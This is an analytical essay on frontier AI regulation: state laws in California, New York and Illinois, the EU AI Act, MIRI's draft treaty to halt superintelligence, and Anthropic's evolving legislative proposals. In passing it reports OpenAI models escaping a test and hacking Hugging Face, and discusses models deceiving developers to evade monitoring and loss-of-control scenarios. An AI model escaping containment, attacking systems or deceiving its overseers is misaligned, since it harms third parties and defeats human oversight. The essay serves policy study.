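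Newsom signed the resulting bill, SB 53, on September 29, 2025, with Anthropic's endorsement. DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) predicted that it would be the country's broadest public transparency law for AI developers. The law covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 FLOP, the training threshold in Biden's order. Some duties apply only to large developers, which Mayer Brown (2025) describes as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates. These developers must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document on how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

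New York's RAISE Act started out tougher than California's law. It originally allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offense and $30 million for later ones, IAPP reported. The bill as introduced would also have required outside audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Lawmakers dropped the audits and cut the penalties before Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026. That version (New York State Senate, 2026) is still stricter than California's law in some ways. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules.

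Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on July 6, 2026. It uses much the same definitions as the other two state laws, but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) identifies the act's audit requirement as the first for large frontier developers.

The EU's AI Act is older than all three and covers much more than frontier models. It gives developers of the largest general-purpose models extra duties to evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. CSIS notes that the Act words these duties broadly. Most of the detail is in a Code of Practice, which companies can choose to sign.

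| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the EU's AI Office |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| Publication | Framework, and a report with each new model | Same, with the framework "in detail" | Same as California | Technical documentation for regulators; the Code adds a safety framework |
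| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| Outside audits | Optional | Optional | Yearly from 2028 | The Code requires outside evaluation, with exceptions |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Regulator | Office of Emergency Services and attorney general | Department of Financial Services and attorney general | Emergency management agency and attorney general | European Commission, through its AI Office |
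| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |

All three states shorten the incident deadline to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The European threshold is ten times lower, so it covers many more models. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed three models above 10^26 FLOP and around 15 between the two thresholds. The true numbers were probably higher, since developers rarely publish their training compute. The EU can also designate a smaller model if it seems dangerous enough. No state agency can do that, though California's Department of Technology must review the definitions in SB 53 every year and may recommend changes, according to the National Law Review.

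The revenue test also means that a startup could raise billions of dollars from investors and train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP without needing a safety framework or an audit, as long as it sold nothing. It would only have to report incidents and publish basic facts about any model it released. A company that wants to build superintelligence before it sells anything is one of the risks the transition plans describe.

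### What a framework has to contain

SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it "approaches" a list of topics (Public.law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). The topics include how the developer decides whether a model's abilities could cause a catastrophe and what it does about them. The law doesn't specify which tests to run or how much risk is acceptable.

A very thin framework can therefore comply. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) gives the example of xAI, which meets the requirement with a "barebones framework" that describes the company's practices in cursory and general terms. Bullock, who works at LawAI, sees no realistic way for California to demand the level of detail that xAI's competitors usually provide.

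The penalties can even favor developers that make vague commitments. Under Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026), a developer can owe up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. Suppose one company promises that outside experts will test every model for help with biological weapons before release, and another writes only that it takes biological risks seriously. If both release an untested model, the attorney general has a good case against the first and very little basis for one against the second. A company can also loosen its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

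Publication still has some value here, because customers, journalists and legislators can compare the two documents and ask the second company why it promises so little. The law also makes publication mandatory, so a developer can no longer stop when it becomes inconvenient. New York might get more from developers, because its law requires a description "in detail" and its new office can add publication requirements.

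### Which incidents count

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Pho (2026) wrote in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the hack. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both SB 1047 and SB 53, called this a mistake. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, now wanted a stronger law.

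Such a serious event could fall outside the law because of how the law defines incidents. The definitions are nearly the same in all three states, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets them out in full. Stolen model weights or a loss of control count as a "critical safety incident" only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the risk has to threaten more than 50 people with death or serious injury, or more than $1 billion in damage. A break-in that injures nobody and costs a few million dollars meets neither test. The European definition of a serious incident includes serious cybersecurity breaches, so a similar hack could be reportable there if the AI Act covered the model.

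California could still investigate. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). But a subpoena usually comes after the public has heard about an incident, and a reporting duty is meant to ensure that the state learns of it sooner.

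The laws cover deception better. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts as an incident, even if nobody is hurt, when it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Large developers must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessments they make of the risks from using their models internally.

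Officials in *AI 2027* learn about the misaligned model Agent-4 from a newspaper. Under these rules, its developer might have had to report it to a state agency before the leak. But the company could have argued that its evidence was too circumstantial, and a quarterly summary is slow when a model makes a year's progress every week. Even if a state agency had received a report, these laws would not have given it the authority to stop the company from using the model.

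### The Illinois audits

From 2028, Illinois will require each large developer to hire an outside auditor every year. To keep the auditor independent, the state bars either side from having a financial interest in the other and bars the developer from making payment depend on the result. The auditor must get all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, although the developer may require it to read them on site. The developer then has 30 days to publish the report with redactions and send a copy to the state.

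But the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Bullock expects this to start a race to the bottom, in which auditors compete to cause their customers the least trouble. Rules about auditors' qualifications and methods could prevent this, but the act gives no agency explicit power to write them. It requires "generally accepted auditing standards" and "demonstrated competence", but frontier AI auditing is too new for either phrase to have a well-established meaning. Bullock thinks Illinois designed the provision well but lacks the capacity to run a complicated program for out-of-state technology companies.

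An audit also checks compliance, which is a narrower question than whether a model is safe. The auditor reports whether the developer has published what the act requires, followed its framework and set up adequate internal controls. If the framework commits the developer to little, a competent and honest auditor can still find that the developer followed it.

Two laws that California enacted in September 2026, AB 1405 and SB 813, may help increase the supply of auditors. They create a state-recognized framework for AI audits that includes independent verification organizations. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) lists California as the third state with such a law, after Connecticut and Virginia. If these states develop good standards, an Illinois auditor could adopt them without waiting for Illinois to write its own.

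Europe's Code of Practice requires outside evaluation of the model itself, which is closer to what the transition plans call for. CSIS notes exceptions for models similar to one already considered safe and for developers that can't find qualified evaluators. The second exception could apply often if few organizations can test the best models.

### American models in Europe

The AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, including an American developer that trained its model in the United States. The company has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed the compute threshold or will cross it, which can be before training ends.

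The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model directly or through appointed experts, and order a developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or have the developer withdraw it. For a company with $20 billion in worldwide revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in New York or Illinois. Models on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

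This gives the European Commission more power over a released American model than any state regulator has under the three frontier laws, and arguably more than CAISI, which depends on voluntary agreements. The Commission would have to be willing to use that power even though the White House objects to foreign regulation of American technology companies and withdrawing a popular model would hurt European users.

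The main limit, which Aguirre's tiered standards share, is that a developer can withhold its best model from the markets where the rules apply. The Act's duties for general-purpose models largely depend on the company offering the model, or a product built on it, in Europe, so they would not stop an American company from training a much more powerful model for its own AI research.

### Whether states have the capacity

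Bullock argues more broadly that only the federal government can do the hardest regulatory work. AI may become a serious national security problem within a few years, and the response could require complex regulation by people with deep technical knowledge. Federal agencies have far more staff and experience than state agencies, and the Constitution makes national security mainly a federal responsibility. This argument adds to the case he and Winter made in *Radical Optionality* for building government expertise before a crisis.

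He also doubts that New York's rulemaking power will solve the problem. A state financial regulator may lack the expertise to supervise software companies in California, and courts may limit how far it can regulate business outside New York. The Commerce Department, by contrast, has written complicated national rules for decades.

Supporters of the state laws can reply that these laws already bind most of the companies a federal law would. There are few frontier developers, and each wants customers in California, New York and Illinois. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a common regulatory model, and Crowell & Moring says they amount to "essentially a national framework". According to the Daily Herald, Pritzker said at the signing that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation".

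Bullock points out that a House discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, takes some of its transparency provisions almost word for word from California's SB 53, though it would also override many state laws. Illinois will let developers comply with its law through an equivalent federal system if that system includes independent audits, and New York's office may do the same for incident reports.

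The reply works well for disclosure, because a company needs to publish only one good safety framework and a small state office can read it. New York and Illinois will also charge large developers for the cost of administering their laws, so their offices can grow.

State laws work less well as substitutes for federal regulation of dangerous capabilities. Testing whether a model could help design a nuclear weapon requires classified knowledge that state officials don't have. States also can't run national chip export controls or use American intelligence agencies to look for secret training runs abroad.

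However, federal capacity helps only if the government uses it. Bullock concedes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns, but wants Congress to create the powers anyway so that they exist when political pressure grows. Until Congress does, a modest state law in force does more than a better federal law that has not passed. But the Justice Department can challenge a state law in court, and Congress can preempt it.

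### The four federal tasks

Illinois and New York come closest to licensing. A large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement, which mainly identifies the company, its offices, its owners and its contacts. Neither state can reject the statement because a model seems dangerous. A company that doesn't file owes $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of revenue for the smallest company the rule covers. No state requires the approval before training that ControlAI and Aguirre wanted.

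These laws also require little compute reporting. The disclosure statements don't have to include a developer's chips, clusters or planned training runs, all of which interested the Biden administration. S.B. 1047 would have made operators of computing clusters check their customers, but the three enacted laws put no duties on those operators. European notifications reveal some large training runs, but only for models intended for the European market. This information is not enough to keep a complete register of American compute or to enforce a cap on it.

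Independent evaluation is the task with the best substitutes. European regulators can test models on the European market, and Illinois will require audits of every large developer that operates there. Neither measure guarantees that an outsider will examine a model before its developer uses it internally.

US states can't lead a treaty because the Constitution forbids them to make one. The EU can negotiate treaties, but it can't commit the United States to opening its data centers to inspectors.

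## MIRI's international agreement, November 2025

In November 2025 MIRI published a draft agreement under which a coalition of countries, led by the United States and China, would halt progress toward superintelligence but let people keep using existing AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles with commentary and borrows mainly from treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Its aim resembles that of the treaty phase in *A Narrow Path*, but its limits are much stricter.

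Scher and colleagues write that the political will for such an agreement "does not exist today". They wanted governments to have a text ready if that changed. The draft describes how an agreement would work rather than predicting that one will be adopted, but it relies on two governments to run the agreement, and one of them, the United States, is not interested.

Many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10%, and Scher and colleagues argue that no government would accept that risk from any other technology. They also think a national pause would achieve little. If the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, somebody else would probably catch up within a couple of years. The coalition therefore has to either include every country that could build superintelligence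 or prevent it from doing so.

### Limits on training

Members would apply these rules to everyone in their territory:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- Nobody may add more than 10^23 FLOP of training to a model that existed before the agreement.
- Anyone training with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs approval and accepts monitoring.
- Anyone training with less than 10^22 FLOP is free to go ahead.

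The 10^24 FLOP limit is a tenth of ControlAI's threshold for a training licence and a thousandth of Aguirre's cap. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the 10^24 limit. Under the agreement, people could keep using those models but could not improve them much. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and because better algorithms will make a 10^24 FLOP model more capable over time.

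Before a monitored run, the developer's government would send the training code, data and estimated FLOP to the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's expert staff. Inspectors from the United States and China would visit the site, and both would have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list. The technical body could request copies of the model during training and pause the run if it saw something worrying. It could also make exceptions, even above 10^24 FLOP, for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

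### Finding and watching the chips

Inspectors can't check a training run they don't know about, so members would gather their AI chips at declared sites. The rule covers any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares this to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. Owners would keep ownership of their chips. Large data centers could stay where they are, under monitoring, while owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a shared site and use them remotely.

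The chip limit and the training limits fit together. An H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10^15 operations a second with 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format that speeds up training. Suppose a developer gets half that speed in practice. Sixteen chips then perform about 1.58 × 10^16 operations a second, so the largest unregistered cluster would need:

- 10^22 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) = 6.3 × 10^5 seconds, or 7.3 days, to reach the monitoring threshold;
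- 10^24 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) = 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or two years, to reach the ban.

Someone cheating with one such cluster could easily pass the lower threshold in secret but would need a long time to reach the upper one. Ten such clusters working together could reach it in 73 days. Unlike ControlAI's US brief, the agreement treats chips that work together as a single cluster even if they are in different places, but inspectors would still have to find them.

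Scher and colleagues propose finding the largest clusters first. Their deadlines closely follow the time each size would need to reach 10^24 FLOP:

| Cluster size (H100s) | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

This schedule is more realistic than the agreement's, which gives members 120 days to find and gather every covered cluster. Satellites can detect the biggest data centers by their buildings, power lines and heat. To find smaller ones, officials would need sales records, interviews and sting operations. Smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, so sales records would miss many chips.

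Monitors would also track new chips from the factory onward, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members would normally refuse to sell chips or chipmaking machines to countries outside the coalition.

At the declared sites, inspectors would use cameras, power measurements and repeat runs of declared work to check what the chips were doing. They could also limit the connections between chips. With 2025 algorithms, training a model requires much faster connections than running one, so a data center with slow connections could serve existing models but not train a large new one. If inspectors still couldn't tell what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

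### Research bans and enforcement

Chip limits alone would not stay effective for long. Sixteen chips would need about two years to train a 10^24 FLOP model today. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, so after four years the same chips could match that model in nine days. In December 2025 MIRI published an analysis suggesting that the fall might be as fast as 60-fold a year, which would cut the time to 12 days after one year.

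The agreement would restrict research into better ways to train general-purpose AI, training across scattered sites, more efficient AI chips and improved chip manufacturing. A division of the technical body would decide which research to ban and which to allow under monitoring. Members could not fund, teach or publish banned research. Work on specific applications, such as diagnosing disease, would stay legal.

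To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview former AI researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organizations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Members would also offer asylum to whistleblowers.

A country accused of cheating would have five days to explain itself. If the explanation was unsatisfactory, the other members could demand an inspection, impose sanctions or ban visas. As a last resort, they could sabotage or bomb the suspected facility. The attacking country would have to say publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop, and the other members would agree not to treat a proportionate strike as aggression. Scher and colleagues cite the attacks on Iran's nuclear program as a precedent. A country could leave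 the agreement with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters first.

Congress would probably have to write much of the agreement into American law, as it did for the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1998. The government can already take private property for public use if it pays the owner, so it could probably compel owners to move their chips. The research ban would have a weaker legal basis. Since 1946, federal law has treated some nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone creates it, even in private, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether that violates freedom of speech.

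### From a central agency to two governments

An earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The draft has the same 16-chip limit but a very different governing structure. An International Superintelligence Agency would verify compliance, under a council of 15 countries that would usually decide by majority vote. Under Article IV, the agency would keep reports of training runs confidential unless it found a violation.

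In the November paper, the council starts with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. Both countries run their own verification through their intelligence services, and the technical body must give them everything it learns. Scher and colleagues also added the list of approved training techniques.

Two rivals that would never rely on an international agency for their security would probably accept this more readily. But the paper requires consensus for an inspection, so China and the United States could each veto inspections of their own sites. Under the earlier draft, a majority of the council could order an inspection of a suspicious site in China. A country that vetoed an inspection of its own site would look guilty, and the other could respond with sanctions or leave the agreement. Still, spies would have to do much of the work that inspectors do under other treaties.

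The later versions changed less. In 2026, Scher and colleagues presented a shorter conference paper that makes the same case but omits the appendices, including the text of the agreement. MIRI's plain-language summary, published in May 2026, uses the same thresholds.

### The staged route

Scher and colleagues describe six stages by which the two governments might get there, as "a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation":

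1. The United States and China promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals, elections and similar targets. Each starts tracking its chips and researching verification.
2. Senior officials open secure channels. The countries exchange confidential yearly reports on their most important AI systems and announce large training runs in advance.
3. They negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them.
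4. The agreement takes effect, and other countries join.
5. Members use the time to work on alignment and on problems such as mass unemployment and the concentration of power.
6. They build superintelligence safely.

A president could make the promise in the first stage without Congress. The second stage is harder because the government can't announce training runs it doesn't know about. Biden's reporting requirement would have supplied that information, but Trump ended it ten months before the paper appeared. Developers could disclose their plans voluntarily, but China would have little reason to trust a list if companies could choose whether to appear on it.

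The earlier draft is less gradual. A note in *If Anyone Builds It* advises governments not to start with smaller steps that let AI research continue, on the grounds that the situation is already out of control. The staged approach is a political concession, and it takes time that MIRI doesn't think the world has.

### Four scenarios and the federal role

Six months before the draft, a research agenda from MIRI's team, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), compared four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. It rated each for four risks, including "lock-in," which means getting permanently stuck with something terrible, such as a stable world dictatorship.

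| Scenario | What Washington would have to do | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Help build a system that can stop AI development worldwide, then agree to use it | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | Race to build advanced AI and take control of its development worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | Very little | High | High | Medium | Medium |
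| Threat of Sabotage | Watch foreign AI projects and be ready to disrupt them | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are the team's judgments, and someone more optimistic about alignment would fill in the "loss of control" column differently. But the table shows how much MIRI's preferred scenario depends on the US federal government, which would have to restrain its own companies, share control with China and help police everyone else.

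Threat of Sabotage doesn't need a regulator, since spies and hackers could carry out the sabotage. It does need security at AI companies to be strong enough to keep terrorists out but weak enough for rival governments to get in. Light-Touch is roughly the approach the United States had when the agenda came out. MIRI's team thinks it can't last, because governments will get involved once AI matters enough to their militaries and economies.

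The team addressed the agenda partly to American national security officials. It argued that even those who doubt the case for a halt should want an off switch, which would also help against terrorism. An official could accept that argument and build chip tracking without agreeing to a halt.

### Objections and replies

A government could cheat by hiding a data center from the coalition. Scher and colleagues reply that large data centers are hard to hide because 100,000 H100s use about 70 megawatts before cooling. They admit that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find, but argue that small clusters are slow. This argument depends on the research ban staying in force.

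Another problem is that people could use existing models to invent better algorithms. Inspectors can tell fairly easily whether a data center is training a large model, but detecting this kind of use is much harder. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought that existing models were not obviously good enough at research for this to matter much. Models have improved a lot since then, so an agreement signed now would probably have to monitor their use too, which is more intrusive than monitoring training and may not work.

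Chips with built-in tamper-resistant monitoring would help, but Scher and colleagues expect good versions to take another two to five years to develop. Until then, inspectors would need to be on site.

Critics of a long halt argue that it would also stop useful safety work, because researchers learn a lot from studying more capable models and can use them as assistants. They would rather let developers continue slowly, with strong controls, and use the resulting AI to work on alignment. Scher and colleagues reply that early human-level AIs may be too weak to solve alignment or too untrustworthy to use, and that relying on them would be "an irresponsible gamble". I think the two sides disagree about how hard alignment is, and the agreement's design can't settle that.

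The boundary of the ban is also vague. Under the text, a committee would decide which research brings superintelligence closer, and developers would press it to rule in their favor. A member of MIRI's team conceded in a discussion of the paper that they did not yet have good answers about the details.

The ban also can't cover every way superintelligence might be built. A reader of MIRI's post on the thresholds thought it might be possible with only 10^20 FLOP, which a single H100 could perform in about a day. No inspector could prevent that, and the reader advised building a plan that doesn't depend on preventing it.

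The agreement could enable authoritarianism because it would have governments track researchers and monitor computers, and some could abuse these powers. Scher and colleagues accept this risk but think the alternative is worse, since one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence built by a private company.

Neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt, and Scher and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They expect leaders to change their minds if those leaders come to believe that superintelligence would threaten everyone, no matter who built it. In *AI 2027*, the two countries sign their deal only after the United States has superintelligence, and by then one side is being deceived.

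Under the agreement, China would gain a veto and the United States would give up its lead. But China badly wants its own supply of advanced chips and is trying to build one, and the agreement restricts research on chip manufacturing and lets the United States veto imports of chipmaking machines. China would therefore remain behind in chips for as long as the agreement lasted.

*Local Detours on A Narrow Path* argues that researchers tend to treat the signatories of AI treaties as abstract players instead of governments with particular political systems, and this criticism also applies here. Direct checks on China by American intelligence services partly address the problem, since the plan doesn't rely on Beijing to catch local officials who protect a favored company, but they don't explain why Beijing would sign.

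### A coalition without the United States

MIRI has argued that the coalition could work even if some countries didn't join, provided it controlled the supply of chips. That supply depends on TSMC in Taiwan, ASML in the Netherlands, American chip designers (mostly Nvidia), and the two South Korean companies and one American company that make most of the specialized memory. In theory, China, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could form a coalition without the United States and cut off most of the US supply of new chips.

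A supply cutoff would not stop American developers from using the chips they already have. AI chips typically stay useful for a few years, and it takes very little hardware to exceed the 10^24 limit. If an American company had 100,000 H100s and 99% of them failed, the remaining 1,000 would still reach the limit in 12 days. The cutoff might slow the next generation of American models, but it would not bring the United States anywhere near the agreement's limits for years.

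The coalition could not enforce the rest either. Sanctions on the United States would hurt the countries that imposed them, and no country is going to bomb an American data center. Taiwan would be especially hard to recruit. Scher and colleagues suggest that it could accept inspections without signing, as it does for its nuclear facilities, but it accepts those under a three-way agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency and the United States.

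A coalition without the United States would fail to halt superintelligence, partly because China would have little reason to stay. MIRI warns that countries will not give up their own AI progress while a less careful rival races ahead, and in this case the rival would be the United States, which is already in the lead. *New AI safety treaty paper out*, which summarizes a separate proposal, also concludes that both the United States and China would have to join.

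A few willing governments could still practice parts of the agreement by registering their own large clusters, letting each other's inspectors visit and protecting whistleblowers. They would learn which methods work, and the United States could join later without starting from nothing.

### Preparation without Washington

Scher and colleagues list steps that could start immediately, many of which don't need the federal government. Universities and nonprofits can train inspectors, practice finding data centers in satellite images and develop chips that report how people use them. Countries can tell each other where their large data centers are. An AI company could install monitoring equipment early, so that inspectors would only have to check it.

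Some of this work is under way. In 2026 MIRI published research on detecting secret training spread across many sites, protecting private data during monitoring, and using slow connections to prove that chips aren't training a model. None of it required federal permission. But testing these methods at full scale would require a large data center, and most of the companies with suitable ones would have to volunteer.

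Other steps on the list do require the federal government, such as setting up a hotline with Beijing, directing American intelligence agencies to look for hidden chips and enforcing American export controls. It could do all three without regulating any developer, and the Trump administration already supports some export controls for its own reasons.

Scher and colleagues thought their agreement would have been strong enough if governments had adopted it in 2025. They were less sure about later adoption, because every year more chips spread around the world and developers need fewer of them. Researchers outside government can improve the inspectors' tools in the meantime, but they can't stop inspection from getting harder.

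## Anthropic's requests to Congress, 2024 to 2026

MIRI designed its agreement for governments far more worried about superintelligence than those of 2025. Anthropic has mostly asked for what it thought the government at the time might accept, so its requests grew as its models improved. In 2024 it wanted a law requiring developers to publish their safety policies. By June 2026 it wanted the government to be able to block a dangerous model, and by November it wanted a legal limit on how fast AI can improve AI, though it has never asked for a halt.

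### Transparency first

In a letter to Governor Newsom on August 21, 2024, Anthropic (2024) wrote that the benefits of California's S.B. 1047 "likely outweigh its costs", but that the company was not certain of this. Legislators had adopted many of its proposed amendments and left out many others. Newsom vetoed the bill the next month.

That autumn, Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* urged governments to act within 18 months, by about spring 2026. Its main evidence was the pace of progress. In one year, the best score on a test of real programming problems had risen from about 2% to 49%.

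Anthropic offered its Responsible Scaling Policy as a prototype for a law. Under this policy, the company adds safeguards when tests show a model has reached a dangerous level of ability. Congress would require every frontier developer to publish a similar policy and its test results, with some way to check that they were true. Anthropic saw that a company could comply by publishing a very weak policy, so it also wanted incentives for good ones, though it wasn't sure which would work.

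Anthropic preferred a federal law because the rules would be uniform and federal agencies understand bioterrorism and hacking. A federal law would also strengthen the US government in negotiations with other countries. But Anthropic feared that Congress would be too slow, and wanted the states to act as a backstop.

Anthropic, like ControlAI, answered the White House's request for comments in March 2025. Anthropic (2025) predicted that AI as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most fields could arrive as early as late 2026. It asked the administration to preserve the AI Safety Institute, give government testers classified computers and tighten chip exports to China. It also said that developers should have to test for critical national security risks if there was evidence that AI posed them, but that the government first needed the capacity to gather that evidence. The six areas in Anthropic's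 summary of its recommendations did not include a transparency law.

The administration kept the institute's testing work under a new name, and its Action Plan supported more power for data centers. But it reversed its position and let China buy Nvidia's H20 chip, a decision Anthropic criticized in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in a *New York Times* op-ed in June 2025, calling it "far too blunt an instrument" (The Hill, *Anthropic CEO*). He suggested that federal law could preempt state laws once there was a national transparency standard, but the moratorium would have blocked state laws without creating one.

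Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (July 2025) proposed a transparency standard. The largest developers would publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a system card describing each model's tests and safeguards. Lying about compliance would be illegal, so existing whistleblower protections would cover employees who exposed a lie. Anthropic's example thresholds for a large developer were about $100 million in annual revenue or about $1 billion in annual research or capital spending. Anthropic warned against "rigid government-imposed standards" because methods of testing AI go out of date within months.

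California's SB 53 put much of this into state law. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill that September, but also asked that developers give more detail about their tests and that regulators be able to update the rules. In December Anthropic again asked for a federal version, but the 18 months ended without one.

### Why Anthropic asked for more

On June 10, 2026, Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework, and Amodei published an essay explaining it, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. In the essay, he defends the company's earlier restraint. He argues that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 exactly what form the dangers would take, so a detailed law might have imposed pointless work while missing the real risks. He says Anthropic had repeatedly seen this problem with its own voluntary policies. Transparency was supposed to produce the evidence for better rules later.

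Amodei thinks this evidence now exists, most clearly in Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company's summary of its proposals, reports that the model found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. Amodei now compares frontier models to airplanes and wants a system like the Federal Aviation Administration's, in which a model has to pass safety tests and the government can block or reverse its release. He writes that AI may need stricter rules if it later becomes more like "weaponizable nuclear materials", but he doesn't want to write those rules yet.

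Waiting for evidence works fairly well for hacking, because small attacks usually come before a catastrophic one, but less well for loss of control, because people might not be able to recover from the first real failure.

### What the framework requires

Anthropic (2026) proposed rules that would apply to companies that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The compute threshold is a tenth of the one in the state laws. The spending test would close most of the gap that those laws leave for startups with no revenue.

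Developers would have to test for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The last of these overlaps with ControlAI's ban on AIs improving AIs, but Anthropic would have companies measure and report it. Each company would have to:

- publish and follow a safety framework, name the executive responsible for it, and certify its compliance every year;
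- publish a system card when it releases a model that is materially more capable or has materially weaker safeguards;
- publish a risk report at least every six months, covering the models it offers to customers and any substantially riskier ones it uses internally;
- report a critical safety incident to a government agency within 15 days of discovering it;
- protect its models from thieves and disloyal employees, and regularly test those defenses.

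The theft of a model's weights would count as an incident even if nobody was hurt, which is an improvement on the state laws. But a loss of control would still count only if it caused death or bodily injury, so the Hugging Face hack probably wouldn't have met this definition either.

Within six months of the law's enactment, each company would also have to start working with at least one independent evaluator. The evaluator would get the unredacted risk report, access to the company's most capable models and answers to reasonable questions. It would then publish a review stating whether it agreed with the company about the level of risk. The company could protect confidential information but generally couldn't stop the evaluator from publishing criticism. These reviews would go further than the Illinois audits, which mainly check compliance.

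Fines would rise with repeated violations and with the company's worldwide revenue, though Anthropic doesn't propose amounts.

The second half of the framework is about making society harder to attack. Anthropic recommends screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling respirators for essential workers and paying for repairs to widely used software. These measures mostly need public money, and they would help no matter who built the dangerous model.

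### From testing to a contested block

Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual AI revenue trains a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, 30 times the threshold. In January its tests show the model can guide a beginner through much of the work of making a dangerous virus. The company adds filters, decides the remaining risk is low, and releases the model in February with a system card. The framework doesn't require the company to wait for an outside evaluator, although Amodei's comparison with airplanes suggests that it should.

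The company publishes its next risk report in July. An evaluator then finds an easy way around the filters. By August, when the evaluator concludes that the model poses a significant risk of catastrophe, the public has been using it for six months.

Anthropic describes a government agency that could act on any of four grounds:

1. The company has not completed and published the required documents or evaluations.
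2. The evaluator was unqualified or not independent enough.
3. The evaluator had too little time or access.
4. The company or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with the safeguards in place.

The fourth ground applies here. The agency could seek a fine or stop the company from releasing further models until it fixed the problem. In an extreme case, it could restrict access to the existing model.

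If the company objects that only an expert could get around the filters, and that an expert wouldn't need the model, the next step depends on choices Anthropic leaves to lawmakers. They could let the agency issue an order, which the company could challenge in an expedited court review. Or they could require the agency to sue first, so that the model stayed available until a judge ruled. For an imminent danger, Anthropic suggests a fast-tracked lawsuit or a temporary order that would lapse if a court didn't uphold it.

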